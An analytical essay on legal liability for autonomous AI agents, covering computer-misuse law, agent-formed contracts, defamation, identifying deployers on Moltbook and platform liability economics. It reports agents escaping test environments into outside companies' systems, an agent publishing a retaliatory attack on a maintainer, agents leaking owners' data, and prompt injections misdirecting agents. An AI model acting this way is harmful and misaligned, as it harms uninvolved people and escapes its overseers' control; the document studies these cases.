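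Applied literally, the August ruling would treat the deployer as the one who accessed the company's computer and the agent as a tool. Wu's test is harder to apply, because copying a stolen price list isn't clearly part of the user's errand or a project of the provider's. But a court might not need to decide who "accessed" the computer, because the CFAA also requires the access to be intentional, and this deployer had never heard of the company.

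Real cases of this kind came to light in summer 2026. *Ninth Circuit* (Masnick, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent left its restricted test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also entered outside companies' systems. Anthropic had told some of the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had given them access to the real internet.

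Masnick thinks those models reasonably believed the outside systems were part of the simulation, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concludes that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This disagreement matters for judging the models and whether Anthropic took enough care, but it has little effect on the criminal question, which depends on the intention of a person or company.

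The defence that worked for Perplexity would be weak here because each laboratory both provided and deployed the model, and no customer had given the agent a task. OpenAI seems to be the only party that could have entered Hugging Face's systems, if anyone did.

Intent is the main obstacle to prosecution. Masnick says charges are generally considered unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. He adds that the intrusions did little damage. He also quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that prosecutors would have an easier case if an agent had disrupted critical infrastructure.

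Some people have compared the laboratories with Robert Morris, the student whose self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled much of the early internet in 1988. A court convicted him under the CFAA although he had not meant to cause the damage. Masnick answers that Morris wrote and released the program himself, with nobody else involved. That doesn't fully distinguish the laboratories, which also built and ran their own software. The better distinction is that Morris wanted his worm to enter other people's computers and misjudged how fast it would spread, while the laboratories wanted their agents to attack test systems.

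Carelessness alone is not enough for a conviction. One part of the CFAA punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. A laboratory that repeated a test after learning that its agents could escape would be at greater legal risk, because prosecutors could argue that it knew an intrusion was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. They would still have to prove more than a poor safety procedure. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires an intention to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

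A company whose systems an agent has entered can still bring civil claims, but mainly under state law. A civil suit under the CFAA requires the same intentional access, and Congress expressly ruled out suits under the Act for negligently designed software.

Negligence is the obvious claim, because the company could argue that a careful laboratory would have checked that its test was disconnected from the internet. The main difficulty is that American courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation, when nobody has suffered an injury or damage to property.

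Trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property, may work better. Courts have applied it to computers, though in California the owner must show actual damage to the system or interference with its use. The claimant has less to prove about the defendant's state of mind. Someone who deliberately takes another person's coat is liable even if he sincerely believes it is his own. By analogy, a laboratory that deliberately directed an agent at a computer it wrongly believed was part of its own test could be liable in trespass without being guilty of a crime. The argument is weaker if the agent chose the target itself, and no court has yet ruled on it in a case involving an AI agent.

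### Contracts that no human has read

Contract law is easier to apply to software because US lawmakers planned for it. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Today's AI agents fit that definition well.

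Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. The official commentary explains that the necessary intention comes from people's decision to program and use the machine. So a deployer can't get out of a purchase just by saying she never saw it.

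Section 14 removes only one objection to the contract. The Act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. The seller must also show that the order was the buyer's act, which it would not be if an intruder placed it using the agent's stolen login token. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms and whether a party can get out of them because of fraud or mistake.

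The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset rules. In their commentary, they anticipated that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and left it to courts to adapt the definition. A court could hold that anyone who deploys a learning agent intends whatever it buys. That rule would suit sellers and is probably the right starting point, since the deployer can set a spending limit and the seller can't. The rule fits less well if the agent was only supposed to compare prices.

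A company may also be liable for what its software tells a customer before any purchase. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline later refused him the cheaper fare because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after the trip.

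Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

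The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. It did not find that the chatbot had changed the fare rules by contract. The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline had offered hardly any evidence about how its chatbot worked. The decision's central point is still persuasive, because Moffatt was asking a company about its own refunds, whereas the user in *Walters* had good reason to distrust ChatGPT's answer about a stranger's lawsuit.

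### An order for 1,000 kettles instead of 10

Maya owns a small American hotel. She tells her purchasing agent to buy 10 kettles on an online marketplace, where a seller lists them at $40 each. Her agent then reads a message in which another agent falsely claims that this seller accepts only orders of 1,000 or more. Maya's agent orders 1,000, the seller's software accepts, and Maya owes $40,000 instead of $400.

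She probably has a contract. Under section 14 of UETA, it doesn't matter that no human read the order. Her private instruction to buy 10 doesn't help much either, because the seller could not see it and the order came from her account. Her best hope is to cancel the contract, and whether she can depends largely on who sent the message.

If the seller's own agent sent it, Maya has a strong case. Under American contract law, a buyer can cancel if the other party's false statement about something important led her to agree and she was justified in relying on it. The false statement need not be deliberate. The seller could argue that a sensible buyer would have checked the listing, or that no one should trust an agent that turns 10 into 1,000 without asking. But he chose to use software to communicate for his business, and *Moffatt* suggests that he is responsible for its statements to her.

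Suppose instead that the message came from an agent belonging to Otto, who has no connection to the seller. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, Maya can cancel only until an innocent seller has given something of value or materially relied on the deal. She can probably cancel if she notices the order within the hour, but probably not on this ground once the seller has shipped 1,000 kettles in good faith.

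Maya could also argue mistake. One party's mistake can be enough to undo a contract if the other party had reason to know about it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair, unless the mistaken party bore the risk. The seller will reply that Maya took the risk when she let an agent buy without a limit. If one of his employees saw a 12-room hotel ordering 1,000 kettles and shipped them anyway, Maya would have a much stronger argument that he had reason to know about the mistake.

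If only software handled the order, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The majority looked at what the winning side's programmer had known and believed, and upheld the trades because he had not set out to exploit a mistake. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules but is less useful for an agent whose reaction to a strange order nobody decided in advance.

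UETA's special rule for errors would not help Maya. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the software gave no chance to correct the mistake and the person reports it promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. This protects someone who types two extra zeros on a site with no confirmation page. Maya would have had this protection if she had made the same error by hand, but her agent made it, so she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

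Her loss may be less than the price of the whole order. If she refuses the extra 990 kettles and the seller resells them properly for $36 each, he loses $4 on each. She would owe him $3,960, plus his reasonable costs of storing and reselling them.

Maya could try to recover that money from Otto. If he set his agent to mislead buyers, he committed fraud. If he was only careless, she would need to show negligent misrepresentation, which in American law usually covers people who supply information in the course of business for others to rely on. That might include a dealer whose agent advises buyers, but not a hobbyist whose agent chats on the marketplace. The claim also depends on what care Otto owed as a deployer, and on whether Maya can find him. She is less likely to recover the money from her own model provider, since product liability rarely covers a purely financial loss and the provider's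 terms probably limit its liability.

The marketplace company owes Maya little unless its terms include a promise, such as a refund policy or buyer guarantee, that she can enforce as a contract. It is not a party to the sale, and Section 230 would probably bar a claim that it should have removed the message. Its defence would be weaker if its own AI had written the false minimum, for example in a summary of the listing. Maya could also claim that the marketplace was defectively designed because it let agents place unusually large orders without confirmation, but she would have to show that it had a duty to protect buyers from their own agents.

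The marketplace also cannot always solve the problem by cancelling the order. In *Quoine*, the exchange reversed the trades on its own initiative, and the court held it liable for breach of contract because its terms described completed trades as irreversible. A marketplace that wants to undo agents' mistakes should therefore reserve the power to do so in advance.

A consumer in the EU or the UK would have a much simpler remedy. She can withdraw from most online purchases of goods from a business within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. She may have to pay to return the goods, which could be expensive for 990 kettles, but she would not have to prove who misled her agent. A hotel buying for its business does not have this right.

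## The person who set the agent running, and how to find them

To recover her loss from Otto, Maya would have to show that he is legally responsible for what his agent told hers, and find out who he is. Section 230 would do little to protect him, since the false claim came from his own agent. Maya could argue that Otto himself was careless, that the agent was his instrument, or that he is liable for its actions as an employer is for an employee's.

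### Careless instructions and careless supervision

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that a reasonable deployer would have written different instructions, limited the agent's powers or watched it more closely, and that this would have prevented the harm. The harm must also have been foreseeable. The deployer can argue that it wasn't, because nobody could have predicted what the agent would do after days of choosing its own actions.

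*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) replies that the deployer needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. It cites, among other cases, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen in Scotland left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and caused an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords still held the defendants liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them. On this reasoning, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk its deployer takes.

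Much depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. MJ Rathbun's deployer would describe it narrowly, as a coding tool researching and attacking a volunteer, and could point out that Shambaugh himself calls the incident the first of its kind. But the deployer had told the agent to blog often and answer comments, and had given it a personality file that encouraged it to "call things out". Someone who lets software publish with those instructions can expect it to publish something false about a real person sooner or later.

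Later deployers will find it harder to claim they were surprised. Blycha and colleagues argue that because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, deployers ought to know that such harm can happen. On privacy, for example, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 34.6% of the Moltbook agents it studied had revealed personal information about their owners, including details of their jobs, health and finances. A deployer who now gives an agent both a folder of medical records and a Moltbook account would struggle to argue that a leak was unforeseeable.

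Whether the deployer could have foreseen the harm stops mattering once they know about it. MJ Rathbun reported the complaints about its blog link to its deployer, who told it to act more professionally. If the deployer then read the attack and chose to leave it up, the claim would concern that choice. American defamation law can hold people liable for knowingly leaving a defamatory statement on property they control. The rule comes from cases about things like writing on walls, but it also fits a blog that the deployer can edit.

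California is making a similar argument about supervision against an AI laboratory, OpenAI. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Treating the agent as an instrument or an employee

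The agent's autonomy hardly matters if the deployer ordered the harm. The law has long held people responsible for wrongs they commit through an unwitting person, such as a courier who delivers a document without knowing it is forged. A deployer who told an agent to destroy Shambaugh's reputation would be liable in the same way, even if the model chose every word. The claimant would not need to prove foreseeability separately, because the deployer intended the result.

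The instrument theory is weaker when the deployer sets only a general goal. MJ Rathbun's deployer sometimes told it to "respond how you want". A court that treated everything the agent did next as the deployer's deliberate act would in effect be imposing strict liability.

The law on animals suggests a compromise. Traditionally, the owner of a dog that has never hurt anyone is liable only for carelessness, but an owner who knows that the dog bites is strictly liable for the next bite. By analogy, a deployer who kept running an agent after it had attacked one person would be strictly liable for its next attack. This would be a new rule for software, and the first victim would still have to prove carelessness.

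Employers face a stricter rule. They must pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. A deployer held to this rule would gain little by saying that the agent was unpredictable, and would have to argue that it had acted outside the scope of its work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) raises the question of whether owners of "rogue AI" would make that argument. MJ Rathbun's deployer would struggle to do so, because the agent's job included blogging about its work, and it used the blog to respond to a rejection of its code.

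However, the employer's rule applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, and software cannot legally commit one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, another influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not agents in the legal sense. A court could therefore apply the rule only by analogy.

A deployer has more control over an agent than any employer has over an employee, because the deployer can rewrite the agent's personality file, cancel its passwords or switch it off in seconds. MJ Rathbun claimed the opposite when it objected to the employment analogy in a GitHub post, which Shambaugh reproduces. It wrote that a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, whereas a deployer can do little beyond adding an instruction.

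Roman law had a more graduated rule for slaves, who could trade but could not be sued. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that a master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered. For other transactions by a slave who managed a fund for him, he was liable only up to the fund's value. Under a similar rule for agents, Maya would have to pay for 1,000 kettles only up to the budget she had given her agent. The rule would work badly for defamation, because the damage is unrelated to the agent's budget.

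### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to deployers, model providers and framework authors. According to EPIC, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

AB 316 does not make anyone newly liable. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and the defendant can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. The defendant can also blame "any other person or entity", such as the model provider or an intruder who stole the agent's login token.

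Legislators added these exceptions late. The version the Assembly committee considered in May 2025 contained only the ban. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that this version would remove arguments about foreseeability and so create strict liability. The committee's staff denied this but also quoted another committee's view that the bill was meant to "foreclose" the argument that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The Senate resolved the conflict on 2 September by adding the list of permitted defences.

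The ban's remaining effect is modest. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reports that Senate staff knew of no defendant who had won with the argument the ban forbids, and it cites Air Canada's failed attempt. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal articles site, calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The ban could matter more when a jury divides the blame. In a California personal-injury case, each careless defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and distress. If jurors could assign 60% of the fault to the agent, the victim would never receive 60% of those damages. AB 316 appears to rule this out because an agent is neither a person nor an entity that can be at fault, though this is an inference from its wording.

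In the account Shambaugh published, MJ Rathbun's deployer claimed not to know "why MJ Rathbun decided" to write the attack. If California law applied, the deployer could not use that as a defence. But a court could still consider the statement as evidence that the attack was unforeseeable, and a judge would have to explain to jurors why they could consider it for one purpose but not the other.

### Moltbook's terms before and after the sale

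Moltbook originally had five short rules. Under them, agents were responsible for the content they posted and humans were expected to monitor the agents, according to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Moltbook replaced these rules days after its sale to Meta. Business Insider reported the change on 16 March 2026, according to DigitalToday.

Moltbook's new terms give agents no legal standing and make each user "solely responsible" for what their agents do or fail to do, according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, which summarises a report in The Verge. Users are responsible for their agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", even if nobody intended the result. The terms also set a minimum age of 13 and warn users not to rely on what agents write.

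The old rule did not help victims, because they cannot sue an agent. The new clause is part of a contract between Moltbook and its users. If a deployer complains to Moltbook about damage his own agent did, Moltbook can cite the clause against him. If Moltbook has to compensate somebody else for what the agent did, it could try to recover the money from the deployer, although American courts usually want explicit wording before they make one party pay for another's carelessness. The clause also gives Moltbook some evidence for its Section 230 defence, as GitHub's rule on machine accounts does for GitHub.

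A contract cannot take away the rights of somebody who never agreed to it. Suppose an agent on Moltbook falsely accuses a baker of selling spoiled bread. She has never used the site, so its terms don't bind her, and she can sue Moltbook as well as the deployer. She would probably lose against Moltbook because of Section 230, not because of the terms. Opening an account would not change this much, since the clause makes her responsible for her own agents but does not waive her claims over other people's.

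The baker also could not easily enforce the clause against the deployer. An outsider can generally enforce a contract only if the parties meant it to benefit her, and Moltbook wrote this one to protect itself. The clause may still help her as evidence. A deployer who accepted it was warned in writing that agents can act autonomously and do things nobody intended, which weakens any claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

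### From an account name to a defendant

The baker's search for the deployer would begin with the agent's account. On Moltbook, owners verify their agents by email and through the post on X, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). Luo and colleagues found that 17,745 (84.9%) of the 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February had a linked X account.

A linked account may not help identify the owner. Luo and colleagues retrieved 17,739 of the owners' profiles, and their figures imply that about 39% had no recent original post other than the standard message claiming an agent. The agent's own posts may contain better clues, since many agents reveal details about their owners, but a language model can also invent such details.

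Li (2026) collected 447,043 Moltbook comments for *The Moltbook Illusion* and found that 174,282 had no author name. Someone harmed by one of those comments would need Moltbook's internal records just to learn which account posted it.

The next place to look is the platform's hosting records. These usually include an email address and the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) from which the account connected. An internet provider can often match an IP address and a time to a paying customer. The records may not identify the deployer if they used a service that hides the connection or rented a server under a false name. On 1F916, which has no accounts, connection records might be the only evidence.

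The model provider may know more, since it normally has payment details and its logs may show what the deployer told the agent. But the claimant has to reach the right provider before it deletes the logs. If the deployer ran an open model on their own computer, no provider has logs, and the remaining evidence is on that computer, including the agent's memory files and any old versions of its personality file. Simmons & Simmons' *Moltbook & OpenClaw* (2026) warns businesses that they may have to disclose such records in litigation, and that the records may be incomplete or hard to audit.

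In the United States, a claimant can force a company to hand over records before knowing whom to sue. The claimant sues an unnamed "John Doe" and asks the court for permission to send the platform a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence. The platform will often alert the account holder, who can object anonymously. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, many courts first require some evidence that the claim is sound. The baker would have to show, for example, that the accusation was false.

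She would probably need a second subpoena to turn an IP address into a name, and many states allow only a year to sue for defamation. Federal privacy law generally stops email and hosting companies from giving private litigants the contents of messages, although they can disclose account records. It is unclear how far this applies to a model provider's record of prompts. British courts can also order a company involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer.

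A name on an account does not prove who controlled the agent. During Moltbook's security failure, anyone with an exposed token could post as the agent it belonged to. Blycha and colleagues describe a wider "legal attribution gap" in which current technical systems can show that an agent had permission to connect to a service, but not who is legally responsible for it.

In the MJ Rathbun case, the public trail ended at the first step, with an account name and an email address where no one replied. Shambaugh asked the deployer to come forward and suggested that they prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. The deployer's confession later appeared on the agent's blog. This is good evidence that whoever wrote the confession controlled the blog, but it does not identify anyone. Shambaugh found clues to the deployer's location and background but chose not to publish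 them, because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

A court might have identified the deployer from GitHub's records. The claimant would then have found gaps in the evidence, because the deployer had switched between model providers and no activity logs from outside GitHub are public. Shambaugh also wanted the history of the SOUL.md file, which could show whether a person or the agent added its combative lines, but the deployer released only one version.

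### How much of Moltbook people directed

A claimant who finds the deployer may still have to prove whether a person or the software decided to publish. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told Fortune (2026) that some Moltbook posts were probably written by humans, some by AI, and some by AI on a topic that a human had chosen.

Li tried to separate human influence from autonomous activity by looking at when agents posted. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so its posts should be fairly regular when it is left alone and less regular when a person prompts it. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. If the average is four hours and the standard deviation is 1.2 hours, the coefficient is 0.3. Li classified agents below 0.5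 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The study covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but only 9,838 had made the five posts the method requires. Of these, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group, and 29.9% in between. Shambaugh cites the study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from humans posing as bots, but notes that this might only mean that humans prompted the bots. Li's 54.8% is a share of accounts, not of activity, and it does not show that a human wrote the posts.

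An agent can also look irregular without any human involvement, because it may not post every time it wakes. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, but the gaps between its posts are 4, 4, 28, 4 and 4 hours because it sometimes finds nothing worth posting. The average gap is 8.8 hours and the standard deviation is 9.6, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 1.1. Li's method would classify this agent as human-influenced.

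Neither promotional language in the posts nor the characteristics of the owners' X accounts was significantly related to timing. Li concludes that each measures a different kind of human involvement. That is possible, but it means that neither supports the timing-based classification.

Li therefore relies mainly on Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown in early February, which ended with a reset of every agent's login. Li gives two conflicting accounts of what happened next. In one, human-influenced agents returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. In the other, autonomous agents resumed before their owners got involved, because they needed no manual set-up. The second account does not fit the reset, which required owners to reconnect their agents.

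*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, that people steered 15–20% of active posters to some degree. The estimate is based on posting patterns and what owners disclosed in profiles. Before making it, the researchers removed spam, which made up 58% of the posts they collected. Doing so may have excluded many accounts that people controlled closely.

*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for "puppets", meaning fake accounts that act together. One sign was more than ten agents posting in the same thread within five seconds. The researchers checked 200 flagged accounts and judged 94% to be puppets. They could not tell how many puppets they missed, because nobody has a verified list to compare against.

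These estimates measure different things, and none of them could decide an individual case. A civil claimant usually has to prove that their allegations are more likely true than not. Shambaugh puts the chance that a human ordered or wrote the attack at 25%, so a claim that depended on this would fail on his estimate.

A claimant can avoid much of this problem by arguing that the deployer ordered the attack or carelessly failed to supervise the agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) supports the second argument, finding that files written by humans shape what Moltbook's agents do, although some owners give their agents a lot of freedom. Even a perfectly regular agent may therefore be following harmful instructions.

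Similarity between the agent and its deployer is weaker evidence. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners on 43 measures of topics, values, emotion and style, and found that agents tended to resemble their owners, even when the agents had no public description. An agent whose attack reflects its deployer's known opinions may have picked them up from ordinary use, without being ordered to attack. Proof of an order could still support punitive damages or help a public figure prove actual malice.

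### Harm that passes through many agents

Some harm may not be traceable to any single deployer. Suppose an agent asks on a forum whether a baker's bread is safe. Another agent summarises the question as a complaint, a third reports the complaint as a fact, and 300 others vote for the report. The baker loses her customers, but each deployer can say his own agent did very little.

Mukherjee and Chang call this problem an "accountability chasm". In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The victim cannot sue the agents. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and didn't know about the copying, while the developer can reply that its software has many legitimate uses.

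Whoever plants a prompt injection to steal money is liable for it, but the victim has little chance of finding that person. MacCleery (2026), in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, considers an agent that sends away $500 in cryptocurrency because of a prompt injection. She asks whether the platform, the developer, the plugin marketplace or the owner is liable, and answers "probably no one". This goes too far as a statement of law, but it is often right in practice.

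Existing law can handle parts of the baker's case. The deployer whose agent restated a complaint as fact is the clearest target, because that agent added the false statement. Courts can also help a victim who cannot tell which of several careless people hurt her. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. California's highest court held both liable unless one could prove that he had not caused the injury. That solution worked because both hunters had been careless and were in court, so it would not fit 300 unnamed deployers, most of whom had done nothing careless.

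One person may also run several accounts that appear to belong to different people. Li found that four accounts had produced about 32% of the comments in one set of Moltbook data. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to a single operator, although their comments were more varied than is typical for one account. A subpoena for the accounts' connection records could settle whether one person ran them.

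For cases that really do involve many people, Mukherjee and Chang propose a method of analysing evidence that they call Operational Agency. A court would examine three features of the AI system as indirect evidence about the humans behind it:

- how it pursues goals, as evidence of intent
- how it predicts consequences, as evidence of foresight
- what safeguards it has, as evidence of whether people took reasonable care

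The court would then draw a causal graph connecting the system to its developers, deployers and users, and use it to divide responsibility among them without making the AI a legal person.

In the MJ Rathbun case, the court would look at the "Don't stand down" instruction, any record of the agent predicting how its post would affect Shambaugh, and the lack of an approval step before publication. The graph would connect these to the deployer, OpenClaw's template and the model providers. It would also include Moltbook, where the agent had spent time early on. This would give the court an orderly way to examine the evidence and prevent the deployer from ending the inquiry by pointing to the agent's independence.

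The treatment of foresight is open to a serious objection, because a model's prediction that a post will humiliate somebody doesn't show that the deployer could have predicted it. If the court attributes the model's prediction to the deployer anyway, it comes close to imposing strict liability while calling it fault. Mukherjee and Chang present these features only as proxies for human choices, so a careful court would also ask what the deployer knew about the model, which is much the same inquiry as in an ordinary negligence case.

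Dividing responsibility is also harder than drawing the graph. A line from OpenClaw's template to the attack shows that the template contributed, but not whether its author should pay 5% of the damages, 50% or nothing. And a court can draw only the lines it has records for. In the baker's case, it might be able to reconstruct from public posts how the rumour spread, but she would still need the deployers' names before she could collect anything.

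## How liability rules change spending on oversight

If the baker can't collect damages from anyone, she bears the loss herself, and the next deployer has less reason to supervise his agent. In economists' models, a deployer who only wants to save money will spend on oversight when it costs less than the amount by which it reduces his expected damages. Expected damages are the probability of harm multiplied by the amount he would have to pay.

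Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing $100,000 of harm in a year. Its deployer can cut the chance to 0.5% by spending $800 worth of his time checking its work. If he is liable and can pay in full, his expected cost is $2,000 without checking and $1,300 with it ($500 in damages plus $800 of his time), so he checks. Society gains too, because $800 of effort prevents $1,500 of expected harm.

### Deployers with little money or no known name

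Now suppose the deployer owns only $20,000. A court can still award the victim $100,000, but the deployer can't lose more than he has. He expects to lose $400 if he leaves the agent alone. If he supervises it, he expects to lose $100 and spends $800 worth of his time, for a total of $900. So he leaves it alone, although the agent is as dangerous as before.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that people who can't pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care and also start activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all of it. If the unsupervised agent earns its deployer $1,800 a year, its expected harm of $2,000 exceeds its benefit, but he still runs it because his own expected loss is only $400.

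MJ Rathbun's deployer behaved much as this model predicts. The deployer says they kept personal data away from the agent but did not read the attack on Shambaugh before publication.

Negligence works better than strict liability against this problem. Under strict liability, supervision lowers the deployer's chance of having to pay by 1.5 percentage points, so spending $800 on it is worthwhile only if he owns more than about $53,000. Under negligence, a deployer who supervises properly owes nothing even if the agent still does harm. Supervision then removes the whole 2% chance of paying, so it is worthwhile for anyone with more than $40,000. A deployer with $45,000 would supervise under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell proves the general result, which holds only if the court can tell who was careful.

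A rich deployer whom nobody can identify has the same weak incentive to supervise. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and separate it from the inability to pay. If the deployer owns $100,000 but the victim has only a 50% chance of finding him, he expects to lose $1,000 without supervision and $1,050 with it, so he doesn't supervise. On 1F916, where a key is the only sign of who posted, the chance of finding him is probably much lower. Compulsory insurance would not help unless somebody also checked who he was.

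### Making the platform company pay the rest

Shavell's remedies include extending liability to someone who has money and can control the person causing the harm. A platform company often fits that description. Suppose screening the agent's activity costs the company $300 a year and cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%. If the company must pay the $80,000 that the deployer can't, it expects to pay $1,600 without screening. With screening, it expects to pay $1,100, including the $300 for screening, so it screens.

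The company might do even better by getting the deployer to supervise his agent. Supervision would lower the company's expected damages to $400 but leave the deployer $500 worse off. The company could compensate him with a $500 discount and still pay only $900 in total. This works only if the company can verify that he checks his agent, which Moltbook could not do when it launched.

The company's decision depends on the liability rule. In the table below, the deployer does not supervise, has $20,000, and pays all of it if harm occurs. The harm happens before anyone can complain.

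| Rule for the platform company | Its cost without screening | Its cost with screening | Does it screen? | Expected loss the victim can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | $0 | $300 | No | $1,600 |
| Liability on knowledge | $0 | $300 or more | No | $1,600 |
| Negligence | $1,600 | $300 | Yes | $800 |
| Strict liability | $1,600 | $1,100 | Yes | $0 |

Even with immunity, a company has to pay lawyers to get a suit dismissed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that defends Section 230, puts the usual cost at $15,000 to $40,000, citing a 2019 report by Engine, a group that supports start-ups. If every victim sued and each dismissal cost $40,000, screening would save the company $400 and be worth its price, but few victims sue when they know they will lose.

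Under negligence, a court would ask whether screening was reasonable. Screening costs $300 and prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so a company that skipped it would be careless. A company that screens pays nothing more, and the victim bears most of the harm that gets through. The company also has no reason to adopt precautions that a court wouldn't think to demand. Suppose a further $200 spent on retraining its filter would cut the risk from 1% to 0.6%. The company would spend the money under strict liability because it would save $320, but under negligence it would save nothing unless judges already expect such retraining.

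Another weakness of negligence is that a careful platform owes nothing for the extra harm that comes with growth. If a careful forum doubles its number of agents, the harm its precautions don't prevent roughly doubles too. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) points out that more participation increases a platform's revenue from advertising or data but also magnifies the harm. Strict liability would make the company weigh that revenue against the harm.

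### When a company gains by not looking

Under a knowledge rule such as the EU's hosting exemption, a company that never looks for harmful posts doesn't know of any, so it owes no damages. Screening would cost it $300 and could create liability. Suppose that in a quarter of the cases where harm still occurs, the software had flagged the post and a moderator had left it up. If a court treats the flag as knowledge, the company expects to pay $200 in damages, which brings the total cost of screening to $500. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) cites the complaint that Europe's safe harbours create "perverse incentives for platforms not to monitor online activity".

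The rulings that led Congress to enact Section 230 created a similar problem. In 1991 a federal court dismissed a libel claim against the online service CompuServe because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements in a newsletter it carried. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, a rival service, as responsible for a user's accusations because it had content guidelines and removed some posts.

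Section 230(c)(2) protects a company that removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The statute's central sentence protects the company for what it leaves up. Together, these provisions eliminate the $200 penalty. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act offers less protection, because a flag on a particular post may still count as knowledge of it.

Neither provision gives the company a financial reason to screen, because screening still costs $300 and saves nothing in damages. Many companies moderate anyway because users and advertisers leave a forum full of fraud and abuse. That pressure is weakest when the victim is an outsider such as Shambaugh, whose injury doesn't spoil the forum for its users. The DSA's risk duties are a separate reason to moderate, but they apply only to very large services.

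A knowledge rule works better when harm builds up over time. If half of the $100,000 arises after the victim complains, the company can prevent $50,000 of harm by deleting one post that the victim has already found. The rule helps much less when an agent publishes a password or spends somebody's money, because the damage is complete before anyone complains.

### How much the company should pay

Hua and Spier model a platform that charges its participants a fee and can spend money to find and exclude the harmful ones. They find that platform liability is unnecessary when participants can pay for all the harm they cause. The example here gives the same result. If the deployer supervises and screening halves the remaining 0.5% risk, screening costs $300 and prevents only $250 of harm.

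Hua and Spier find that platform liability helps when participants can't pay for the harm they cause, but that the best amount of liability can be less than the full unpaid harm. Suppose a platform hosts careful and careless deployers who each own $20,000, and it can't tell them apart without checking. An agent earns its deployer $1,800, and a careful deployer spends $800 of that on supervision. The careful deployer also expects to pay $100 in damages, so the platform can charge him at most $900 without losing him.

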